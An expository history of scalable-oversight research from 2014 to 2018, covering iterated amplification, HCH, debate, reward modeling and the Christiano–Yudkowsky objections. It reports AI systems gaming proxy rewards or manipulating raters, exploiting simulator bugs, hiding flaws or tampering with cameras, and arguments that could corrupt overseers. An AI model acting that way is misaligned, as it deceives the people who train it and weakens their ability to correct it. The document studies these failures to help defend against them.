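# From alignment blog posts to the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

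## The supervision problem and the people who worked on it

Machine learning systems improve through feedback from a person or program that can tell their good outputs from their bad ones during training. The supervision problem is where to get that feedback when no person can judge the task unaided. An appendix to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) works through the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. To say which design is better, a person would have to forecast ridership, weigh construction costs against decades of maintenance, estimate how often each system would break down, and find out which riders each would serve badly. They would then have to decide how much each of these things should count, which is partly a question of values.

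An AI system could learn to imitate the verdicts of human planners, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible, and the AI would inherit their mistakes. It could learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Asking planners to rate the AI's designs does not solve the problem either, because a rater who misses a hidden flaw will give the flawed design a good rating, and the AI will learn to produce designs that look good to raters.

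The supervision problem is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Researchers now usually call it scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of that term. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight, which treats human judgement as scarce. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which allows that human judgement may not be good enough. The transit example has both problems, though the second is harder to solve by spending more money.

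### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal is whatever evaluation a system learns from. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) points out that the mathematics of machine learning usually takes the signal as given, though in practice somebody has to produce it. In supervised learning, the signal is a set of examples with correct answers, such as labeled photographs, and the system adjusts itself until it reproduces the answers. In reinforcement learning, the system is an agent that acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. It adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing the next action, to collect as much reward as it can over time.

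Christiano and his co-authors sort tasks by which of these two kinds of learning they call for and by who or what can supply the signal:

| | A program can supply it | A person can supply it | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

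Most machine learning in 2018 dealt with games or with image classification and similar tasks. Reinforcement learning from human judgement was only starting, and nobody had a general method for the tasks in the right-hand column. The paper also lists tasks there like setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

Board games show how far a system can go when the rules supply the training signal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, playing both sides of every game. It began with random moves and knew only the rules. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations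 before choosing a move. At the end of the game, a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured, and the adjusted network plays the next games. After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero was outplaying Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it.

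No person rated AlphaZero's individual moves during training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe in *AI safety via debate* that only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can assess one of its Go moves, whereas a novice can count the score once the game is over. A transit plan has no final score to count. Both of OpenAI's 2018 papers take AlphaZero's training as a model, and both need a substitute for the rules of the game.

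### Learning from human preferences

For tasks in the middle column, the simplest approach is for a person to demonstrate what to do. But Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that the demonstrator must already know a nearly optimal way to do the task, and that an agent that imitates the demonstration will not usually perform far better than humans.

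People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that fact. Three processes run at once. An agent acts in a simulated environment. A human overseer, the person who supplies the training signal, watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score, and the agent trains on the scores by ordinary reinforcement learning. If R1 and R2 are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that the overseer prefers clip 1 is

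P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins in much the same way. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the overseer answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

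The method needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, although it seems hard to write a reward for backflips by hand. On standard simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected this was because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. The Qbert result is a small example of the supervision problem, since how well the method works depends on how well the overseer can see what is going on.

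Irving and colleagues describe tasks as becoming harder to supervise by degrees. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can only judge how well others are done. In still harder tasks, the behaviour is too hard to understand without help, or an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice.

### Proxies, and why stronger systems make the problem worse

People who can't measure what they want tend to measure something related to it. A reward based on such a substitute is called a proxy reward, and it is subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Christiano and colleagues, in the amplification paper, describe an AI system that trains on users' satisfaction ratings. Satisfaction tracks real benefit well enough when no system is optimising for it. Once a system maximises the ratings, keeping up false appearances or manipulating users may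 raise them faster than helping does. Metrics used in machine learning research have the same problem. Leike and colleagues list BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, among several measures that give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

In the 2017 experiments, when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. Some agents trained this way on the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training guards against this, because an overseer who sees the endless rally can rate it lower. But this remedy works only when the failure is easy to see, and an optimistic ridership forecast on page 80 of a transit plan is harder to notice than an endless rally in a two-second clip.

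This gets harder as systems become more capable, because good solutions also start to look strange. Leike and colleagues recall a move by AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. They compare this with agents that exploited bugs in their simulators. Both surprise people, but a useful training signal has to reward the first and punish the second. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and give up much of what the system could do for them.

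### The people and their institutions

Paul Christiano wrote the early blog posts and co-authored two of the three 2018 papers. He finished a PhD in learning theory at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Daniel Filan's introduction on the podcast AXRP. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, because without it people could take the time to understand what they were building. Under that pressure, a safe training method that is much more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones will probably go unused. Everything he proposed was therefore meant to be competitive with unsafe methods.

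Geoffrey Irving led the debate paper at OpenAI. He later moved to Google DeepMind, where he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras reworked the scheme in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Dario Amodei, who was also at OpenAI in 2018 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, co-authored the debate and amplification papers and the 2017 paper on preferences. Jan Leike led the November 2018 reward modeling paper at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He and Christiano are the first two authors on the 2017 paper, so the two laboratories had already developed a method together before they published separate plans for extending it.

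The best-known critics worked outside both companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's 2015 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, concentrates on formal theory, on the grounds that little was known about how superintelligent systems would be designed. Christiano worked from existing training methods. He was also less pessimistic. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) lists his disagreements with MIRI's researchers, including that he saw no good evidence for confident pessimism. They also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years to pass between AI systems that double human productivity and AI systems that make human labour obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see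 a good chance of it taking a single month. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash, belonged to none of these institutions and made his objections mostly in comment threads.

Ought, a small research nonprofit with Christiano on its board, studied whether people can break a hard task into pieces small enough for separate workers to manage, an idea called factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) counts factored cognition among the approaches most closely related to debate.

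### Where they wrote

Christiano published mainly on a blog on the publishing site Medium, first called *AI Control* and later *AI Alignment*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported the blog with a grant. His index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last updated in February 2016, lists 41 entries. For one early proposal, he asked readers to comment on individual sentences on Medium and to discuss the big picture on a forum. The essays and the debate about them stayed separate in this way for years.

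Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts in 2009. *A Brief History of LessWrong* says that activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead, and that a new team took it over in 2017. In 2015, MIRI opened a more technical venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, to the public after several months of private use. Its announcement, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, named a post by Christiano among the articles already there. Many early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. In *Welcome, new contributors!*, the moderators listed general advances in machine learning as off-topic unless an author applied them directly to MIRI's research questions. Christiano's ideas about training AI systems therefore had readers well before 2018,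 but those readers were more interested in logic and decision theory than in neural networks.

All three of the 2018 papers came out as preprints on arXiv, an online archive that machine learning researchers read and that the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991. Preprints are papers made public without waiting for a journal or conference. Peer-reviewed journals and conferences send each manuscript to specialists who had no part in the work, and they look for errors, ask for changes and advise on whether to publish. arXiv does not review papers this way. Its moderators check that a submission fits its subject area and has scholarly value, according to Rutgers University Libraries, so a posting there doesn't mean that any referee has approved the paper. Some arXiv papers are also reviewed elsewhere. The 2017 preference paper, for example, appeared in the proceedings of NIPS (now NeurIPS),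 a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

### Dates, 2014 to November 2018

- **2014:** Christiano begins to publish proposals for training AI systems on an overseer's judgement.
- **March 2015:** MIRI opens the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public.
- **June 2016:** Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors post "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the source of the 2016 definition of scalable oversight.
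- **June 2017:** Christiano and colleagues post the method of learning from human preferences.
- **December 2017:** Silver and colleagues post the AlphaZero results.
- **May 2018:** Irving and colleagues post "AI safety via debate".
- **19 October 2018:** Christiano and colleagues post "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts".
- **Late October 2018:** The LessWrong team launches the AI Alignment Forum, the successor to MIRI's forum.
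- **19 November 2018:** Leike and colleagues post "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling".

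## Amplification on the blogs, 2014 to early 2018, and its changing names

In amplification, an overseer calls on several copies of an AI system, and together they form a more capable but slower system. Distillation trains a fast AI system to reproduce what the slower system does or approves of. Iterated amplification alternates the two, so the fast system from one round supplies the copies for the next. Christiano developed this scheme in blog posts over several years, and its name kept changing.

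| Term | Date | What it named |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | 1 December 2014 | Agents that take the action their overseer would rate highest |
| Act-based agents | Undated, after December 2014 | A family of agents guided by their users' short-term preferences |
| HCH | 29 January 2016 | An ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves |
| ALBA | February 2016 | A specific training scheme |
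| Capability amplification | 2 October 2016 | The step that makes an agent more capable |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | By March 2018 | The whole loop |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | The whole loop, under a shorter name |

### Approval instead of goals

In 2014 most writers on AI safety assumed that advanced AI systems would pursue goals, and asked how to give them acceptable ones. Christiano proposed doing without goals in his first post in this line of work, which the explanatory website Arbital also carried as *Approval directed agents*. In his proposal, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

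Christiano worried that a small mistake in specifying a system's goals would give the system a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Mistakes in approval seemed milder to him. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur acts half-heartedly, and somebody notices. Hugh's job is also easier than defining a good future for the whole world, since he only has to judge what Arthur should do next.

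Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across, even though a collapse would be much worse than a detour.

The larger drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which is a poor use of a strong chess program. Three weeks later, on 21 December 2014, Christiano proposed a solution he called bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one that is slightly smarter, and that one can oversee another. Hugh would use Arthur's help when rating Arthur's actions, so the overseer would improve along with the agent,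 an idea that every later version of the scheme keeps.

Christiano used the wider label "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents and two relatives he had already discussed. Imitation learners do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners do what the user would prefer. In his post on act-based agents, which survives on Arbital, he grouped all three because they rely on what the user wants in the short term, and he credited Yudkowsky with the name. In chess, a short-term preference might be to castle now, while broader preferences are to win the game or to have people respect the team that built the program.

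Christiano thought such agents would need only a rough understanding of people, because even a poor model of a user predicts that the user would not approve of being killed. Yudkowsky disputed this. Christiano also admitted that the agents have only as much foresight as their users, who would need to be about as intelligent as their machines. He again proposed letting users get help from other AI systems of the same kind. The label fell out of use, but its breadth was useful later, when the scheme had to cover both imitation and ratings.

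### HCH and why nobody can run it

Approval-direction relies on what Hugh would say after long thought, which is vague. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano gave this ideal a precise form. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had that same machine. He can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. "HCH" stands for "humans consulting HCH", a recursive acronym of the kind Yudkowsky had suggested using. Christiano called HCH his best precise specification of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

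A question from *Capability amplification*, which Christiano posted later that year, makes a small tree. His version has two levels, and the question about 100 millilitres extends it to a third:

- Which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar?
  - How do you measure solubility? *By how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.*
  - How much salt dissolves in a litre of water? *360 grams.*
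    - How much salt dissolves in 100 millilitres? *36 grams.*
  - How much sugar dissolves in a litre of water? *2 kilograms.*

A separate copy of Hugh handles each line. The copy with the litre of salt water multiplies 36 grams by ten and passes the result up. Hugh, at the top, compares the two amounts and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

The tree ends only if the questions get easier further down. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, every copy does the same and no one does any work. When the post reappeared on LessWrong in November 2018, a commenter suggested avoiding this by having Hugh answer the question if he can and otherwise split it into parts. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a subtler problem. HCH could return an answer that brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer, and this would also fit the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition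 can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

Running HCH exactly would require unlimited perfect copies of one person, and time would have to stop for each copy while the copies below it worked. Cousin_it therefore asked about a finite version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from not knowing calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers to information held elsewhere. He said most people were less optimistic. If everyone used all ten questions, the tree would need about 1.1 billion days of human work, or three million years.

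HCH can also be described as the limit of repeated amplification. The process starts with a policy that does nothing. Amplifying it means giving it to Hugh, who gets no help from it and works alone. In the next round, Hugh can consult copies of Hugh working alone, and each further round adds a level. Under some simple assumptions, according to *Capability amplification*, the sequence converges to a policy very similar to HCH. That policy has a short description, but no computer program can compute it exactly. It can still serve as a standard for the trees that people can build, and any task that the infinite tree can't do is also beyond every finite tree.

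Christiano also defined versions that a machine learning system could approximate. One of them, max-HCH, is a reinforcement learner that searches for the output a person would rate highest, where the person can consult max-HCH before rating. Arbital's version of the HCH post compares this with maximising the score that HCH itself would give, which is close to the original idea of approval-direction. Christiano thought HCH's scores would probably lead to better actions, but ordinary methods cannot train on them because nobody can obtain them. A real person can supply scores with help from the system being trained, which is close to the later scheme.

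### From ALBA to capability amplification

HCH defines a target but not how to train a system to reach it. In February 2016 Christiano proposed ALBA, a scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner. A person trains a first agent, the person and copies of that agent together oversee the training of a stronger one, and the process repeats. According to the introduction to his *alba* code, the program used mocked-up AI capabilities because the point was to make every step exact, and the system had "a number of deal-breaking problems". Later work kept the training loop but dropped the name ALBA.

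By October 2016 Christiano was treating one step of ALBA as a problem of its own. He had called the step "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad, because people use "bootstrapping" for many things and a policy can improve in ways other than capability. He renamed it capability amplification, the problem of using a policy A to build a better policy, A⁺, with almost no limit on time or computing. In his example, A takes one second to run and a person has a whole day, enough time to call A up to 86,400 times in sequence.

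He described several ways to spend the time, each more powerful than the one before:

- A copy of the agent thinks up a hint, and a "leader" copy uses it to answer.
- The leader asks as many copies as it likes whatever questions it likes.
- The copies can ask further copies, and can send pointers to other agents, which lets them pass on more than fits in a message.
- All the agents share a large external memory and can run programs on it.

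He defined reachability to measure how far such methods could go. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some intermediate policy that is itself reachable from A. An obstruction splits the policies into a low group and a high group such that amplifying a policy from the low group never produces one as good as any policy in the high group. A process that starts in the low group stays there, however many rounds it runs.

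His example of an obstruction is a person whose brain contains a random rule that assigns a one or a zero to every string of ones and zeros. The only way to learn the rule's answer for a string is to read the string to the person, at one digit per second, and ask. If each amplification step lasts a day, which is 86,400 seconds, no number of rounds or copies can reveal the answer for a string of 86,401 digits.

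He seemed more worried by the example of a textbook on general relativity. Each copy of Hugh works for one day and has never encountered calculus, so perhaps no copy can come to understand the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences together. Christiano said only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

Separating this step gave him a narrower question than how to align AI in general, because the person starts with a slightly weaker policy and can be extremely wasteful. He suspected the narrower question might still contain the hardest part. He also thought it was probably a poor topic for machine learning researchers and a better one for people inclined toward philosophy. Two years later, he and his colleagues tested amplification with neural networks.

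### The loop and the argument for it

The part that stayed the same through all the later names is a short procedure:

1. Start with an aligned agent, perhaps one that a person has trained on tasks simple enough to judge unaided.
2. Amplify it. The person works on a harder task with many copies of the agent.
3. Distil the result. Train a new, fast agent to do what the person and the copies do together, or to do what they approve of.
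4. Repeat with the new agent.

To assess a transit plan, the person in the first round might have some copies each forecast ridership on one line and others estimate maintenance costs, then combine their answers. The new agent would learn to produce similar assessments in one step. In the next round, the person would use copies of that agent to help compare whole city plans.

Christiano summarized the argument for this loop in a November 2018 comment on Vika's *New safety research agenda*, a LessWrong post about DeepMind's reward modeling paper. He hoped to show that amplification preserves alignment, that distillation preserves it as long as the expert doing the training is smart enough relative to the agent, and that amplification produces experts who are smart enough. ALBA had relied on an earlier form of the same argument.

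This is an outline of a proof by induction. The first agent is aligned by assumption. If agent n is aligned, the amplified system built from it is aligned and smart enough to train agent n + 1, which is therefore also aligned. All three claims in that step have to hold in every round, and Christiano called them a hope. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of getting through 100 rounds would be about 37 per cent. He expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either amplification or distillation, but he still liked the division because each half looked easier than the whole.

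The condition about smart experts exists because an overseer weaker than the agent may not notice what the agent is doing wrong. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu compares the loop to taking two steps forward and one step back. The new agent is stronger than the old one but weaker than the amplified version of the old one, so its overseer remains stronger than it. Running thorough checks every time would take too many resources, so the overseer runs them at random and heavily penalises anything subversive.

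Zhu also explains why corrigibility may need to be the property that passes from round to round. An instruction that travels through 100 layers of well-meaning assistants can arrive badly distorted. A corrigible assistant keeps its overseers informed and able to correct it, and asks when it is unsure what they want. Christiano allows for this in his comment, where he says the loop might preserve alignment, corrigibility or something similar. How far people can rely on corrigibility was one of the main disputes in the comment threads.

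### Looking for a name in early 2018

By early 2018 readers were asking what to call the scheme. In one comment thread, a reader asked whether there was still no name for "Paul Christiano Style" amplification, worried that without one it would always look like one man's pet idea, and suggested "Anthropomorphic Simulators". Christiano replied that the idea was not really about simulators, because distillation would probably combine imitation with reinforcement learning. At the time he preferred "iterated distillation and amplification", a name he thought had come from some combination of Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely recommended summary of the scheme, and Daniel Dewey.

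A commenter objected that the name was too general, having heard that it also covered AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. The name does fit, since AlphaGo Zero trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. The search that finds better moves is the amplification, and training the network to match them is the distillation. Another participant agreed that the name distinguished Christiano's approach from MIRI's but not from existing AI systems. The commenter added that this might be an advantage if Christiano wanted to present his approach as the natural next step in AI development.

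The objection seems right about the name, which leaves out the person. In Christiano's scheme a person decides how to divide the work, whereas AlphaGo Zero amplifies with a fixed search procedure. But putting people into the name would also have been a problem, because Christiano said in his comment on DeepMind's paper that the human is not really essential. He thought the loop might well start from some simple core of corrigible reasoning instead.

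Nobody in the thread settled on a name, but Christiano said his group would soon publish on a prototype and would probably choose one then. In the meantime, several names were in use. Yudkowsky's critique of 16 March 2018, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, uses "capability amplification" in its title and both "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" in its opening sentence. The paper published in October used "iterated amplification", as did Christiano's collection of posts on the AI Alignment Forum that autumn, though many people kept saying "IDA".

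### Which changes were more than new names

The last two names changed only the presentation. "Iterated distillation and amplification" showed newcomers both halves of an existing loop, and "iterated amplification" was a shorter version of that name. Christiano similarly told readers in his introduction to the 2018 collection *Iterated Amplification* that four of its core posts describe variants of one idea from different perspectives, and that they could pick the clearest and skim the rest.

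ALBA changed the idea by turning a view about what agents should aim at into a procedure for training them. Christiano changed it again with capability amplification, when he isolated one step of the procedure and asked what that step could never achieve. It is less clear whether HCH changed the idea. Christiano wrote that he had already discussed many variants and mainly wanted a handy name, but unlike "what Hugh would say after long thought", the definition gave people something exact to argue about. The term "act-based agents" grouped proposals he had already made.

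Some of the largest changes came without a new name. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a black-box search, in which designers test many possible agents without understanding how they work inside, could produce approval-directed agents. He later added a note to his 2014 post saying that he no longer agreed and now aimed at systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting neural networks. The change had begun by the time he wrote *Concrete approval-directed agents* on Arbital, where he assumed a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm was available and asked whether such systems would become more helpful as they became more capable. Without this shift, amplification would have had little to offer the machine learning researchers who read the 2018 papers.

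The meaning of "HCH" changed in a similar way. By 2018 Christiano usually meant a stronger version, in which the people in the tree can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory, while most readers still pictured the plain tree from 2016. The difference matters in the relativity textbook example because people who share a memory can build knowledge that none of them holds alone.

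The term "distillation" also covered more than one method. Zhu says it is a common misconception that each new agent only imitates the amplified one. In Christiano's version, reinforcement learning was supposed to provide most of the assurance of alignment. The amplified system would help set the reward and question the new agent about its reasoning. One reader of Cotra's summary thought the imitation version was safe but the reward version was not, and asked for separate names for them.

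## Objections in posts and comment threads, 2016 to 2018

The argument for iterated amplification depends on alignment surviving both steps of every round, and by early 2018 critics had questioned each step. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, posted on 8 March 2018, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He already knew of many possible problems, so he was most interested in arguments that the natural fixes fail too. He also judged the approach by the extra cost of safety, which he hoped would shrink towards zero as a share of the total as AI systems became more complex. A fixed overhead equal to the cost of an unaligned system would make him pessimistic, and if the overhead grew faster than that cost, he would consider the approach doomed.

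The contest closed on 20 April. Wei Dai won $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces and for the discussion around it. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a comment about security. William Saunders, who took part in many of the threads, won $2,000 for a post that explained a constraint on the design, though Christiano considered it a clarification rather than a new observation. Yudkowsky wrote the most sweeping critique on 16 March, and MIRI published it on 19 May with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

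### Aligned parts and aligned wholes

Yudkowsky's main argument was about amplification:

1. An agent's good intentions can guide only what the agent understands.
2. An amplified system consists of many workers with one day each, and none of them understands what the whole system is doing.
3. The workers' good intentions therefore cannot guide the system, so the fact that every worker is aligned is no reason to expect the whole to be.

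Yudkowsky compared Christiano's proposed system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows only English follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the person inside does not choose the dish. Yudkowsky had once asked Christiano what a large group of workers would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, and none of whom sees the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

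Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts were enough to make the whole system aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He planned to build weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them without adding any, and repeat. This answers the argument as Yudkowsky stated it, because the agents no longer need to understand the whole, but somebody still has to know which ways of combining them are harmless.

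Christiano conceded in *Universality and security amplification* that this is hard to know. A worker might ask its helpers what the user values, and then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they make the system optimise for a guess about the user's values that may be wrong and that the user gets no chance to correct. When Saunders asked what the worker should do instead, Christiano suggested asking what to do given that these values are only a best guess, since the answer can then include checking with the user. He thought a sensible human operator would not be enough, and he expected the scheme to go well only because he expected progress on the theory of what makes a system incorrigible.

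Yudkowsky also doubted that the workers could be intelligent as a group and still understand what they were doing. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing it in full. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would explain this method to someone without calculus. He argued that the workers would either fail or, as in the Chinese room, mechanically run an intelligent program that none of them understood.

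Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment. He ruled out the Hessian-free example because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought they disagreed about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results. They did not choose one in the exchange.

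Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to agreeing on a related limit. AlphaGo's training depends on a rule outside the system that determines who won. Yudkowsky pointed out that amplification has no such rule, so it can get only as far as the people in it would get by thinking indefinitely. Christiano accepted this and expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers. Yudkowsky was prepared to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But he understood that the real scheme would start with something less capable, and he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

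### Inexact copies and hidden extras

Yudkowsky was excited by the scheme's use of imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a result without ruling out side effects, which he called the X-and-only-X problem. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it and looking at the cube, but much harder to verify that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

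He argued that the scheme could not keep this advantage:

- If the imitation has to be exact, the AI needs all of the person's abilities in addition to its own. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and nobody would yet have a way to align it.
- If the imitation can be inexact, everything depends on the kind of error. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent is probably still safe. A copy that merely fools human judges could have any hidden property that people cannot detect.

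Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation and said he had never meant to. He proposed two other defences. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter agent supervises a weaker one and understands how it chose an action well enough to notice hidden harm. The weaker agent might, for example, share part of its neural network with a second system that generates explanations. The second was a set of techniques for finding situations in which an agent would behave catastrophically, or for showing that none exist. The imitations could then be clumsy without being dangerous. If either defence turned out to be impossible, he wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

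By then Christiano had already given up on another defence. Yudkowsky recalled a plan to train about a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and to consult a real person wherever they disagreed. He roughly estimated that ruling out the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of human work. Christiano thought clever mathematics could greatly reduce that number. He had become pessimistic about the plan for another reason, which he credits in *Prize for probable problems* to Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, and to discussions with others there.

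Their argument concerned how much longer an honest predictor's description is than a dishonest one's. If a search favours short descriptions, each extra bit roughly halves the share of predictors that are honest. With 20 extra bits, only about one in a million would be honest, and they persuaded Christiano that the real number of extra bits was reasonably large. Taylor also examined a proposed repair for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones. The worry is that some of those programs have aims of their own and predict well only until it suits them to stop. The repair relied on weighting cases by importance, and Taylor argued that it fails completely if the weights are even slightly wrong. This made Christiano very sceptical of all such repairs, and more sceptical of direct attempts to build a predictor free of such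 programs.

So the critics won the argument about ensembles. Informed oversight is still an open problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI system that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras, and the system may "know" about the tampering even though the pictures it predicts look fine. They call extracting that knowledge an open problem and think it is central to aligning powerful systems.

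The defence also assumes that the overseer is the smarter party, which amplification is supposed to guarantee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives estimates for the opposite case, in which trusted models supervise somewhat stronger ones in a series of steps. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about 91 per cent of the available points. These estimates suggest how unreliable oversight could become in Christiano's scheme if amplification failed to keep the overseer ahead, though they do not test the scheme itself.

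### Attacks on the overseer

A clever argument might persuade even a well-meaning worker to sabotage the project, and adding more copies of that worker does not help, because an argument that persuades one will persuade them all. Christiano therefore proposed security amplification. In a procedure he called meta-execution, workers split a question into simpler ones, and split those again, until every piece is too simple to contain a dangerous argument, so no worker has to consider anything as complex as the original question.

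To say what "simple" means, Christiano imagined a person picking questions at random by various harmless methods. If μ(Q) is the chance that the person picks question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

A question that turns up about once in a million tries has a complexity of 20 bits, using base-2 logarithms. Suppose workers can split every question more complex than some level k₀ into simpler pieces, and suppose the simplest question that can corrupt a worker has a higher complexity, kₐ. The group can then reduce any question to pieces that are all below kₐ and therefore safe. An attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one worker, and building groups out of groups should increase the required complexity further.

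A subquestion can be simpler than the full question because many different questions lead to it. Someone might need the date of an event to work out whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. The question about the date is therefore more likely to come up at random than either of the larger questions.

Christiano was sure his definition was not the right one, but he used it to quantify the risk. He calculated that ten people could write two million test questions a year. Because they would concentrate on suspicious questions, he thought it would be easy to check whether 10⁸ random questions contained an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and unsafe relying on 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He was unsure where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

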